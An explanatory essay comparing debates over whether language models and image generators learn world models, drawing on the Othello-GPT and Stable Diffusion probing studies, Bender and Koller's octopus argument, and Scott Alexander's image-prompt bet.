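# World models in image generators and language models: how the two debates compare

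## What the dispute is about, and how the models and tests work

A generative model is a neural network that produces new text, images or video after training on very large collections of examples. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and a diffusion model, the common type of image generator, learns to remove noise from a picture. Researchers disagree about what else a network learns from such a narrow task. Some think it builds a *world model*, which in the most modest sense is an internal representation from which a simple function can recover the state of whatever the data are about. Others think it stores *surface statistics*, regularities among the words or pixels themselves, with no representation of what produced them. Still others think it learns a patchwork of partial rules that works on familiar cases. The debate started with language models, and there is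 now a parallel one about image and video generators.

On the older half of the dispute, language-processing researchers split almost 50–50 in a 2022 survey over whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in a non-trivial sense. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell (2025) cites the survey in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* and gives an example of why the answer matters in practice. A network was trained to classify photos of skin lesions, and the malignant lesions in its training photos more often had rulers beside them. It became more likely to output "malignant" when a photo included a ruler, a pattern that stops giving good answers on photos where rulers and malignancy don't go together.

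Two experiments make the general question testable. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. They asked whether the model represents which squares hold black discs and which hold white, even though it was never given a board. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, asked whether Stable Diffusion, an open-source text-to-image generator trained on flat images, represents how far away each part of a scene is. Both teams answered yes, but people still argue about what their results establish.

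### What a next-token model receives

A language model works on tokens, which in ordinary text are words or pieces of words. In Othello-GPT, each token stands for the square where a player put a disc. There are 60 possible tokens, because the four centre squares are already occupied when the game starts.

The network first turns each token into a vector, here a list of 512 numbers whose starting values are random. Eight layers then update these vectors one after another. Within each layer, an operation called attention lets the vector at one position take in information only from that position and earlier ones. The network uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for each of the 60 possible next moves. The training program compares these probabilities with the move that came next in the recorded game, then shifts all the network's weights slightly so that this move would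 have received a higher probability. Li and colleagues did this with 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and, separately, with about 112,000 championship games, four fifths of the roughly 140,000 they had collected. To run the trained model, a program feeds it the opening of a game, picks a move from the output probabilities, appends that move and repeats the process.

The network never receives the board, the colours of the discs, the rules, or even the fact that square C4 is next to square B4. But a list of moves fully determines the board, and a short program could compute it. The input therefore contains the information about the board, though not in a simple form.

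Commercial language models begin with the same kind of training on internet-scale text. As Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, that text is full of descriptions of events, actions and their consequences, and developers follow the prediction stage with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A representation inside a finished chatbot therefore may not come from next-token prediction alone, which complicates any argument based on it. Othello-GPT avoids this complication because its training has no second stage.

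### What a latent diffusion model receives

Stable Diffusion follows a design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). It has two main parts, which engineers train separately. One is an autoencoder (a VAE). Its encoder compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the *latent*, and its decoder turns a latent back into a picture. Rombach and colleagues included this step to save computation. Most of the bits in a digital picture record detail that people can't perceive, and the autoencoder removes that detail before the most computationally intensive training begins.

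The other part is the denoiser, and the dispute is about what goes on inside it. Its training on a single picture has four steps:

1. The encoder compresses the picture into a latent, *z*.
2. The training program picks a step number *t* at random and adds random noise *ε* in the amount that belongs to that step, which gives a noisy latent *z*ₜ.
3. The denoiser receives *z*ₜ, *t* and an encoding of the caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise.
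4. The program takes the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise, ‖*ε* − *ε*_θ(*z*ₜ, *t*, caption)‖², and adjusts the weights to shrink it.

The caption enters through cross-attention, which lets each position in the latent grid draw on the caption's words. To make a picture, the program starts from a latent of pure noise, and the denoiser removes the noise gradually, over 15 steps in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The decoder then turns the result into the visible image in one pass. Some newer generators use a network trained to output a velocity, the direction in which to move the sample. The tutorial *Diffusion Models* (2025) covers this approach under the name flow matching.

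This procedure uses no depth maps. Chen and colleagues chose version 1 of Stable Diffusion because its successor incorporated depth information. The denoiser does receive captions, though, and a caption can mention what stands in front of what, so it is slightly too strong to say that the model gets only flat pictures.

In Othello-GPT, researchers can examine one vector per layer for each move. The denoiser has one per layer for each grid position at each denoising step, so researchers can also ask at which step a representation of the scene appears.

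### Probes and their scores

A network's *activations* are the numbers its inner layers compute as it processes an input. To test whether they contain information about a property, researchers run the network on many inputs, save the activations at some layer, and label each set with the property's true value. They then train a second, much smaller model, the *probe*, to predict that value from the activations, and test it on examples it wasn't trained on. If the probe predicts well, the property is *decodable*.

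A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the activations for each answer. The nonlinear probe in the Othello study has one extra layer, which sets negative intermediate values to zero before a final weighted sum. The method depends on keeping the probe this simple, because a big enough probe could work out the Othello board from the move list alone, and we would then learn nothing about Othello-GPT from its success.

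The labels for the Othello probes are exact, because the rules determine whether each square is black, white or empty after a given series of moves. A generated picture of a hotel room has no real room behind it to measure, so Chen and colleagues took their labels from two other networks, MiDaS, which estimates relative depth from a finished picture, and TRACER, which outlines the most prominent object. They trained their probes on 246 generated pictures and tested them on 371. A good score means that a probe agrees with MiDaS or TRACER, which is slightly weaker evidence than agreement with the scene itself.

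Four measures recur in this literature:

| Measure | Typical use | Calculation | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | categories, such as the state of a square | share of held-out cases that the probe gets wrong | 0 |
| R² | quantities, such as latitude or a date | 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared deviations from the average) | 1 |
| Dice coefficient | outlines of objects | twice the number of pixels two outlines share, divided by the sum of their sizes | 1 |
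| RMSE (root mean squared error) | depth maps | square root of the average squared error, in the units of the label | 0 |

An R² of 0 means the probe does no better than always predicting the average, and on held-out data it can fall below 0. Two outlines of equal size that share half their pixels have a Dice coefficient of 0.5. RMSE is the hardest to interpret alone, because an error of 0.5 is small if the labels vary widely but large if they hardly vary.

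### Controls and interventions

None of these scores means much without a comparison. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong on about 47% of Othello squares. Li and colleagues also trained linear probes on a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights, and these were wrong on only about 27%, because even an untrained network passes along a good deal of information about its input. Comparing the trained network with a random one is a *control* that isolates the effect of training, and Chen and colleagues ran the same control on a randomised Stable Diffusion. A different control gives the probe the raw input, to test whether the property was easy to extract before the network processed it.

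Even when a test successfully decodes information from a network, the network may not use that information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, illustrate this with an analogy. If someone throws block letters that spell a word into a pond, the right apparatus might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word, and nothing in the pond uses it.

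The remedy is an *intervention*, which is based on the idea from the philosophy of science that X causes Y if changing X, with everything else held fixed, changes Y. In the Othello study, the researchers stop the network partway through a run and choose one square to change, say from white to black. They adjust the activations in small steps until the probe's output matches the altered board, with every other square unchanged, and then let the run continue. They repeat the edit at each later layer because those layers also use unedited information from earlier moves. If the network's predictions now match the legal moves on the altered board, the representation affected the output.

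Chen and colleagues run nearly the same test on pictures. They shift the outline of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction, adjust the denoiser's activations during the early steps until the probe decodes the shifted outline, and check where the object ends up in the finished picture. They keep the prompt and starting noise the same. As a null case, both studies also score the unedited output against the altered target. *Steering*, a cruder form of intervention, pushes the activations along one fixed direction without using a target state.

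### Maps, simulators and causal models

Part of the dispute is over what "world model" means. Zhu calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous", and Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, complain that it covers predictors, representations and causal models, which involve different commitments. Mitchell relays a useful ranking from the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas, based on the questions each model can answer. The lowest is a lookup table of stored answers. Next is a map of the solar system, which shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can also show where the planets will be relative to one another tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier.

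Othello-GPT is claimed to represent the current state of the board, and Stable Diffusion the depth of the scene it is generating. Neither claim implies that the network can or cannot compute what would happen next.

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by acting, "world model" has usually meant a simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber built one for simple video games in *World Models* (2018). An autoencoder compressed each frame into a short vector, a second network predicted the next vector from the current one and the player's action, and a tiny controller chose the actions. In a car-racing game, the controller averaged 632 points with only the compressed frame and 906 when it also had the predicting network's internal state. For another game, they trained the controller entirely inside the simulation, then moved it to the real game. In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems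 learn and reason* (2022), LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the term similarly, for a module that fills in what the senses miss about the present and predicts the states that would follow from a proposed series of actions.

Video generators are hard to classify. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* that most of them keep no separate variable for the state of the scene and instead condition each prediction on the stored history of frames. They also note that an apple in a generated video may fall because the network has learned something about physics or just because the prompt mentioned falling.

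A causal model is more demanding still. An ordinary probabilistic model can give the chance of rain when the barometer is low, written P(Y | X = x). A causal model can also give the chance of rain after someone has forced the needle down, written P(Y | do(X = x)), which is the same as it was before they moved the needle. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent able to keep performing well across a large enough set of such forced changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The theorem covers tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't alter the environment, such as classification. Its premise is hard to meet, because "large enough" in the proof means all mixtures of a broad class of interventions. The theorem is also a way to infer a causal model from behaviour rather than by probing.

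### A definition that experiments can check

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) tried to define the map sense precisely. All three worked on the Othello study, and Viégas and Wattenberg also worked on the Stable Diffusion study, so they are not neutral. But their definition sets conditions that their own earlier results could fail.

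It starts from a world *W*, an observation function *α* that turns the world into data *X*, and a network *f* that turns the data into an output *Y*. Cut the network at some layer, so that *f* = *f*₂ ∘ *f*₁. The first part, *f*₁, computes the activations *Z* from the data, and the second, *f*₂, computes the output from the activations. The network contains a world model *M* if there is a simple function *g* such that, for every state *w* of the world,

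φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(*α*(*w*))).

φ describes the world directly in terms of *M*, and *g* is in effect a probe. For Othello, *w* is a game in progress, *α* maps it to its list of moves, φ maps it to the state of the board, and *g* has to recover the same board state from the activations. In practice, the equality only has to hold approximately. Both φ and *g* must come from a class of simple functions fixed in advance, such as linear functions or, for φ, descriptions that a person can readily understand. Otherwise, one could pick any *g*, define *M* as whatever it outputs, and find a world model in every network.

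The fit with an image generator is looser. When Stable Diffusion starts from noise, there is no observed scene, and Chen and colleagues' study takes its depth labels from the finished picture. The "world" in that experiment is therefore the scene the picture depicts.

The three researchers take their own worked example from a paper that predates both studies. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) trained a network to predict the next byte (roughly, the next letter) in 82 million Amazon reviews. The value of one of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. A simple threshold on this *sentiment neuron* classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, and using all 4,096 units raised that only to 92.88%. In the terms of the definition, the world includes the reviewers and their feelings, *M* is the reviewer's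 sentiment, φ is a human labeller's judgement, and *g* selects this one unit.

Meeting the basic definition is fairly easy, so Li and colleagues add further conditions.

A world model is **learned** if no equally simple function could have recovered it from the input. Suppose the data are successive readings of one quantity from a system with *n* dimensions. A theorem by Floris Takens implies that, under mild conditions, any 2*n* + 1 consecutive readings already contain a smoothly distorted copy of the system's full state, so finding that copy inside a network is little evidence that the network learned it. The sentiment neuron counts as learned if "equally simple" means picking out one letter of the review. The case is weaker if word counts are allowed, because Radford and colleagues list a linear classifier on counts of short word sequences that scored 91.87% on the same film reviews. Whether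 a world model counts as learned can therefore depend on how the input is described.

A representation is **emergent** if no simple function could recover it from the model's output. (The word does not refer here to abilities that appear suddenly during training.) A network trained to label sentiment has to represent sentiment to do its task, but one that outputs only the next letter has no such direct requirement. The condition is harder to apply to image generators, because a viewer or MiDaS can recover depth from a finished picture. Whether a representation of depth is emergent therefore depends on whether a simple function of the output would be enough to recover it.

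A **causal** world model affects the output. Formally, the state of *M* must predict some aspect of the output, here its tone, even when someone changes the activations by hand. Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment neuron at 1 or −1 while the network wrote, and got favourable or unfavourable reviews respectively, though some of the unfavourable ones still contained a kind sentence. If *M* determined the whole output, it would be *causally complete*, which Li and colleagues think is possible for small artificial tasks but unlikely for anything like ChatGPT. Richens and Everitt use "causal" differently, to describe a model of what causes what in the world. A sentiment neuron can affect what the network writes without the network having such a model.

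Lastly, a world model may be only **local**, valid for some subset of situations. Li and colleagues give the example of a language model that tracked the effects of actions in one narrow domain after being tuned on it, but there was no evidence that it used this representation when processing other text. They suspect that researchers will find at most local models in general-purpose systems.

The definition concerns a network's internals, not its accuracy. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly from a stored table of move sequences, but Li and colleagues see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. Because the equation needs to be only approximately true, a network can also contain a world model and still produce many of its answers by brittle shortcuts. Li and colleagues deliberately leave simulation out of the definition, so a network can satisfy all its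 conditions without being able to work out what an action would lead to. The networks that Ha and Schmidhuber call world models do not necessarily contain one in this sense.

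## The view that generators only reproduce surface patterns

By the definition above, whether a network contains a world model depends on its internals, but the best-known argument that language models lack one starts from their training data. Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) called language models "stochastic parrots" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, and the nickname became widely used.

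The two papers make separate claims, though people tend to quote them as one argument. The *grounding claim* is that text alone can't teach meaning, because nothing in it ties the words to what they are about. The *surface-statistics claim* is that a trained model holds only information about which forms tend to go together, and no model of the world. A network could in principle work out an accurate map from text and still have nothing that connects the map to a real place. In that case the grounding claim would be true and the surface-statistics claim false.

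### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define *form* as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. Formally, this is *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that people can use *e* to evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering *i* from *e*.

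A listener starts with an expression's standing meaning, which the language supplies and which stays the same in every use. The listener then works out the speaker's intent from that meaning, the situation and a guess about the speaker's state of mind. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", that person has to work out that the photographer wants a hand inside the coat flap. A language model's training data contain the expressions but neither the standing meanings nor the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that the data can't teach the relation between expressions and intents.

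In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate deserted islands and type messages to each other over an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is extremely good at finding statistical patterns, and eventually it can predict how B will answer almost anything A writes. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends the kind of praise B used to send after similar-looking messages. A is satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't help. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, an OpenAI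 language model from 2019, they got back "You're not going to get away with this!"

Chatbots in 2026 give sensible advice about bears, so that demonstration no longer works. One explanation is that the octopus overheard only two people's chat, while a modern model's training text describes countless bears, sticks and ropes. Bender and Koller anticipated this reply and argued that the quantity of text makes no difference, since the octopus may listen for as long as it likes. That is a fair answer to whether the octopus has learned what "bear" refers to, but a poor defence of their prediction that its replies will eventually give it away. They made that prediction because people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies.

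This is the weakest step if we take the argument to be about world models, because it treats memorised pairs as the only alternative to meaning. A learner could instead build an internal model of whatever produces the text and use it to answer new messages, as Li and colleagues claim Othello-GPT does with the board. Bender and Koller don't quite rule this out. They accept that language models learn a good deal of syntax and some similarities of meaning between words, which they call a useful but incomplete reflection of actual meaning.

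Bender and Koller's example about the programming language Java shows more precisely what the training data leave out. A program's meaning is the function from its inputs to its outputs, so it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Suppose engineers train a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and then ask it what a program will output. Bender and Koller thought it patently unfair to expect a right answer, since the code alone includes no information on how to run it. Colleagues pointed out that this code includes unit tests, short checks that state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed, but said a developer would have to equip the learner to identify and interpret such tests.

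A network that predicts the next token lowers its error by correctly predicting the expected value in a unit test, and it doesn't need to be told what a test is. Ordinary text has many similar passages, such as match reports with final scores or directions that end at a named street. If these passages count as partial grounding, "only form" describes real training text less accurately than it describes the messages on the cable in the octopus thought experiment.

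In one respect, no performance could refute the grounding claim, because one could always reply that the task doesn't require understanding. Bender and Koller considered translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, with no translated pairs. They wrote that if these systems ever matched those trained on translated pairs, the result would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggested it could instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

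### From the octopus to the parrot

*Stochastic Parrots* is mostly about harm. It covers the energy and money that large models consume, training text that over-represents dominant viewpoints, and fluent output for which nobody is accountable. Only a few sentences discuss how the models produce text. Bender and colleagues write that this text is not grounded in an intention to communicate, "any model of the world", or any idea of what the reader is thinking. They describe a language model as haphazardly stitching together linguistic forms from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine and "without any reference to meaning".

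"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that text from a language model isn't grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine cannot do so. This reason supports the claims about intent and the reader, but not the claim about the world, because a network could learn how a board or a city is laid out from text that nobody addressed to it.

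Some experimental evidence supported the surface-statistics claim. BERT, an early Google language model, had done very well on tests of argument and inference. In a study that Bender and Koller describe, Niven and Kao added negated versions of the items to one test, so that particular words no longer predicted the answers, and BERT's score fell to chance. McCoy and colleagues built an inference test in which word overlap between two sentences was a misleading cue, and BERT did significantly worse than chance. These experiments are well designed, because a model that relies on shortcuts does badly on them. But they show only that one model relied on shortcuts in two tests, not that language models contain nothing else.

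Bender has kept to both claims as the models have improved. In March 2025 she debated Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had led a well-known paper on "sparks" of general intelligence in language models. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), she said the claim that these systems understand is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, from data that companies don't hide. She also said that text that looks like reasoning tests only how closely a system models its training data. Bubeck agreed that benchmarks don't show understanding, but thought people can judge it by interacting with a system and testing how deep its answers go.

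Bender (2026) repeated the octopus argument in a February lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, again concluding that an intelligent learner with access only to form learns only patterns in form. She added an example of how much people supply when they interpret words. Someone wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. A friend says that it is. The first person infers that the friend recommends the umbrella, but the friend objects that she said no such thing. Both understand the friend's sentence but disagree about what she committed herself to by saying it.

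Bender's fullest recent statement on mechanism is her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As an alternative to the claim that language models reason, she proposes that the system models the distribution of word forms and repeatedly outputs likely next words, and that the people who test it interpret the result as reasoning. She adds that claims about capabilities have no support without a theory of how the system produces its right answers. This is a reasonable demand, and researchers are trying to meet it with probes and interventions. But her alternative needs such a theory too, because "modelling the distribution of word forms" describes what training rewards, and a network could do that with or without a world model.

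The same article has a good example of why conversation is weak evidence either way. ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, ran on a small set of rules, some of which turned a user's statement into a question. Its programmer, Joseph Weizenbaum, got around its lack of world knowledge by giving it the role of a psychotherapist, who can keep a conversation going with hardly any such knowledge.

A milder reading of the critique doesn't conflict with the probing results. In *🎯🦜*, the artist Eryk Salvaggio (2026), who is sympathetic to the parrot paper but had no part in it, takes its sentence about a "model of the world" to be about what the *text* rests on, not everything the system contains. He accepts that a language model has a model of its own closed world, made from the way people talk. If it looks up a timetable to check whether a train has left, the state of the train still reaches it as more text.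 On this reading, a probe that finds a board or a map inside a network doesn't count against the claim. The reading saves the critique from refutation but gives up the surface-statistics claim as this debate usually understands it.

### Pixels in place of words

The surface-statistics claim can also be made about image generators, with pixels in place of words. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Sora has not “learned physics”*, made this argument about Sora, OpenAI's video generator, after a podcaster credited it with learning physics on its own. Marcus compares Sora with a physics engine, a program that tracks objects and their locations, computes how they change over time and renders a view. Objects in a physics engine continue to exist when they are hidden. In OpenAI's demonstration videos from early 2024, people, animals and limbs appeared and disappeared, chairs levitated,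 and a basketball passed through the rim and exploded. Marcus concludes that Sora "knows only about pixels and image spaces, not objects", and that it follows image prediction over physics whenever the two conflict.

These failures are good evidence that Sora was not a reliable simulator, but much weaker evidence that it lacked a world model in the map sense. A network could represent where objects are and still render them badly.

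The contrast between pixels and objects is also hard to test with errors such as vanishing limbs. Real footage almost never shows a limb vanishing in plain view, so a model with excellent pixel statistics would avoid that error too. Separating the two explanations requires cases where the most familiar-looking continuation differs from the physically correct one. Some physics benchmarks for video models try to supply such cases.

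### Is a photograph better grounded than a sentence?

The grounding claim is harder to transfer, because photographs and sentences are related to their subjects in different ways. Light from the scene produces a photograph. If a dog moves to the left, it will be further left in the next photograph whatever the photographer believes or wants to communicate, but a sentence about the dog changes only if a speaker notices the move and chooses to mention it. The rules that turn a scene into a picture are also nearly the same from one photograph to the next. Distant things take up less of the frame, and near things hide what is behind them. The case for better grounding is therefore that an image model's data carry traces of the scene, from which a model could infer what the scene was like.

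Bender and Koller's argument is about linguistic form, and they accept that a model could learn more about meaning if its training text came with perceptual data such as photos. But they also imagine a model trained on English text and, separately, on a very large collection of unlabelled photos. They argue that this model could not say how many dogs in a picture are jumping, because nothing in its training connected the word "dogs" with any part of any photo. Stable Diffusion's training pictures come with captions, so by Bender and Koller's standard it receives a link between words and pictures that a text-only model lacks.

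However, both kinds of network receive only arrays of numbers. The image model has no access to the causal link between the dog and the photograph, just as the octopus has no access to the islands. Text also has causes in the world, since people who write that it rained usually do so because it rained. Bender and Koller describe the messages on the cable as a projection of what A and B intend. A photograph is more literally a projection, and it also loses information, since a small object close to the camera can produce the same picture as a large one far away. On this view, photographs and text differ only in degree, and the path from world to data is shorter and more regular for photographs.

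Many training pictures aren't photographs. A cartoon or an oil painting shows what its maker wanted to show, so it is closer to a sentence than a photograph is. Someone who takes a generated picture for a record of a real scene is making roughly the same mistake as A in the octopus thought experiment, who takes the octopus's messages for another person's.

Bender and Koller also cite evidence that exposure to pictures and words together may not be enough to learn a language. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television reportedly did not learn German from it, and in one experiment, infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person but not from television or radio. Television presents images and speech together, but it lacks a person who attends to the same thing as the child. This evidence is about children, and the Dutch observation was only a passing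 remark in its source, so it's hard to say how much follows for a network trained on a vast number of captioned pictures.

The two sides partly mean different things by "grounded". In one sense, data are grounded if they vary regularly with the state of the world. Photographs are better grounded than sentences in this sense, so depth and layout should be easier for an image model to learn. A world model in the map sense requires only this kind of grounding. The other sense is access to what a speaker is trying to communicate, and pixels alone add little to that.

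### When the outputs improve

A bet between the blogger Scott Alexander and a commenter called Vitor tested a prediction that came from the surface-statistics claim. Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) traces the bet to June 2022, when OpenAI had just released the image generator DALL-E 2. It could draw most of the things a prompt mentioned but got the relations between them wrong. Alexander expected the problem to go away within months. Vitor replied that the central problem was the inability to handle meaning "in ways requiring an actual internal world model". He thought that solving it would be "AI-complete", or about as hard as building human-level AI.

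They bet $100 on five prompts:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, whose shoulder has a raven on it that holds a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

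Alexander would win if, on 1 June 2025, the best available generator got every detail right in at least one of ten pictures for three of the five prompts. Another blogger, Gwern, would settle disagreements. Alexander declared victory after three months, but readers objected, and professional data labellers at the company Surge ruled against him.

| Date | Generator | Prompts correct | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
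| June 2022 | best model then available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 of 5 (Alexander had counted 3) | Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Google Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander; Gwern confirmed the win |

The early errors were what one would expect from a generator that only reproduces surface patterns. In the 2022 pictures, the lipstick was on the astronaut instead of the fox, presumably because lipstick in pictures is usually on people. By 2025 the generator got all five prompts right on the first try, so these prompts no longer provide evidence for this view.

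Vitor's prediction assumed that such prompts require an internal world model and that these systems wouldn't acquire one any time soon. At least one of these assumptions was wrong, but the result doesn't show which. 4o may represent a scene in which the lipstick belongs to the fox. Or the prompts may never have required a world model, since English grammar already specifies who wears what, and Bender and Koller accept that a model can learn syntax from form. A defender of the surface-statistics claim can choose the second explanation without contradiction, but the claim then predicts much less than Vitor thought.

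Alexander doesn't think the two explanations are very different. In his view, systems move from matching shallow patterns to matching deeper ones, and "real understanding" is our name for matching patterns as deep as those humans can match. He also reports that 4o couldn't get everything right when he asked for a fox in lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a particular headline, while a raven on its shoulder held a key. He compares this to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, but admits he can't prove the comparison is apt. A generator could fail in this way whether it has an internal scene of limited capacity or no internal scene at all.

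Language models' results in mathematics undermine the argument from weak outputs even more. In 2026 they solved open problems, in many cases with proofs that a computer program checked step by step. GPT-2's answer about the bear is no longer evidence of what such systems will never do. The surface-statistics claim also becomes harder to state, because it is odd to explain a new proof by how closely a system models its training data.

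The grounding claim still stands. Stepan Nesterov, a Stanford doctoral student, explains in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026) that a proof in David Hilbert's sense is a sequence of formal statements. Each statement is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B". A program can check such a sequence without information about what its symbols mean, so a system that handled only form could produce correct proofs. But developers who train a model on a proof checker's results are giving it something besides text, rather like the unit tests that Bender and Koller accepted as partial grounding.

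## The case for an internal state in a model trained on Othello

The rules of Othello fix the whole board after any list of moves, so researchers can compare a network's activations with an exact state. They can't do this with ordinary text, because nobody can write down the complete state of the world behind a paragraph. Li and colleagues never showed Othello-GPT a board. If a simple probe can still recover the board from the network's activations, and editing that internal board changes the network's predictions, then the claim that such models learn only surface statistics is false for at least one network.

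### What the list of moves leaves out

A game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) divides the rules for a legal move into three parts. The player must choose an empty square. The new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and all the trapped discs then change colour. It must also be that player's turn. Turns alternate, except that a player with no legal move has to pass.

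Suppose Black opens at E3. White's disc on E4 now lies between E3 and E5, so it turns black. White replies at D3, which traps the black disc on D4 and turns it white. The network has received two tokens, E3 and D3, but the two discs that changed colour are on centre squares, which have no tokens. Later in the game, one move can flip discs along several lines, and the same disc can change colour many times, so its colour at move 40 may depend on most of the moves before it. It is much easier to work out whether a square is occupied, because players never remove discs. A square outside the centre is occupied if its token has appeared.

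The moves in the synthetic games are random, so the network can't learn any strategy from them. It can learn only which moves are legal, and that depends on the board position.

After training on the synthetic games, Othello-GPT's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The version that Li and colleagues trained on championship games had an error rate of 5.17%. To check whether the network had memorised games, they removed from the training data every game that opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This excluded about a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%. The test sequences of moves did not appear in training, although some of the boards may have, because different orders of moves can produce the same board.

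The remaining errors are more common late in the game and just after a pass. Cao and colleagues measured the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves, including those it ranks low, and found that it grows over the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) reports that the top prediction was legal in 99.94% of positions overall but in 98.67% of those just after a pass. The list of moves doesn't mark passes, so the network has to infer from the board that the same player moves again.

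### Sixty-four probes

Li and colleagues trained a separate three-way probe (black, white or empty) for each of the 64 squares at every layer. They used both linear probes and probes with one hidden layer. The table gives the lowest error rate across layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
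| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

These rates varied by at most about 0.1 percentage points over 100 repetitions with different random seeds, so the differences aren't noise.

The linear probes did even worse than the table suggests. Discs occupy 47% of the squares, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would have an error rate of 23.5%. The best linear probe's error rate was only three percentage points lower.

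Garg added a control that the original study lacked. He trained simple predictors on summaries of the move list, which recorded whether anyone had played on a square, which player, and how long ago. These summaries describe the board as it would be if no disc ever flipped. The predictors got 80% of squares right, while a linear probe on Othello-GPT's activations got 74% in the same positions. The linear black/white probes therefore provide no evidence that the network computes flips.

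Probes with a hidden layer did far better, with 1.7% error in the seventh layer. In an untrained network, the hidden layer reduced the error by only about one percentage point, so the probes weren't powerful enough to work out the board from just any scrambled record of the moves. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, was still unconvinced when she first read the study, because the activations might be just a compressed copy of the move list, from which the probe worked out the board. The result from the untrained network makes this less likely but doesn't exclude it, because training might arrange the moves in a form that is easier for the probe to use.

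### Editing a disc

The board edits are better evidence because they test the network's own predictions. The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* compares them to rearranging the seeds a crow has laid out to match an Othello game, then hearing the crow announce a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

Li and colleagues edited one square in each of 2,000 test cases. Legal play could produce the edited board in half of the cases but not in the other half. For an edited board with *N* legal moves, they took the network's *N* most probable moves and counted as errors both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

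On reachable boards, the average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On unreachable boards, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59. Since the program always takes exactly *N* moves, each illegal move it includes takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 therefore means at most 6 in 100 edited positions had any errors.

The result for unreachable boards is the stronger evidence of the two. The model's predictions followed the rules on these boards at least as well as on ordinary ones, even though no sequence of legal moves leads to them. A network that had only memorized which moves tend to follow which sequences would have nothing stored for these positions.

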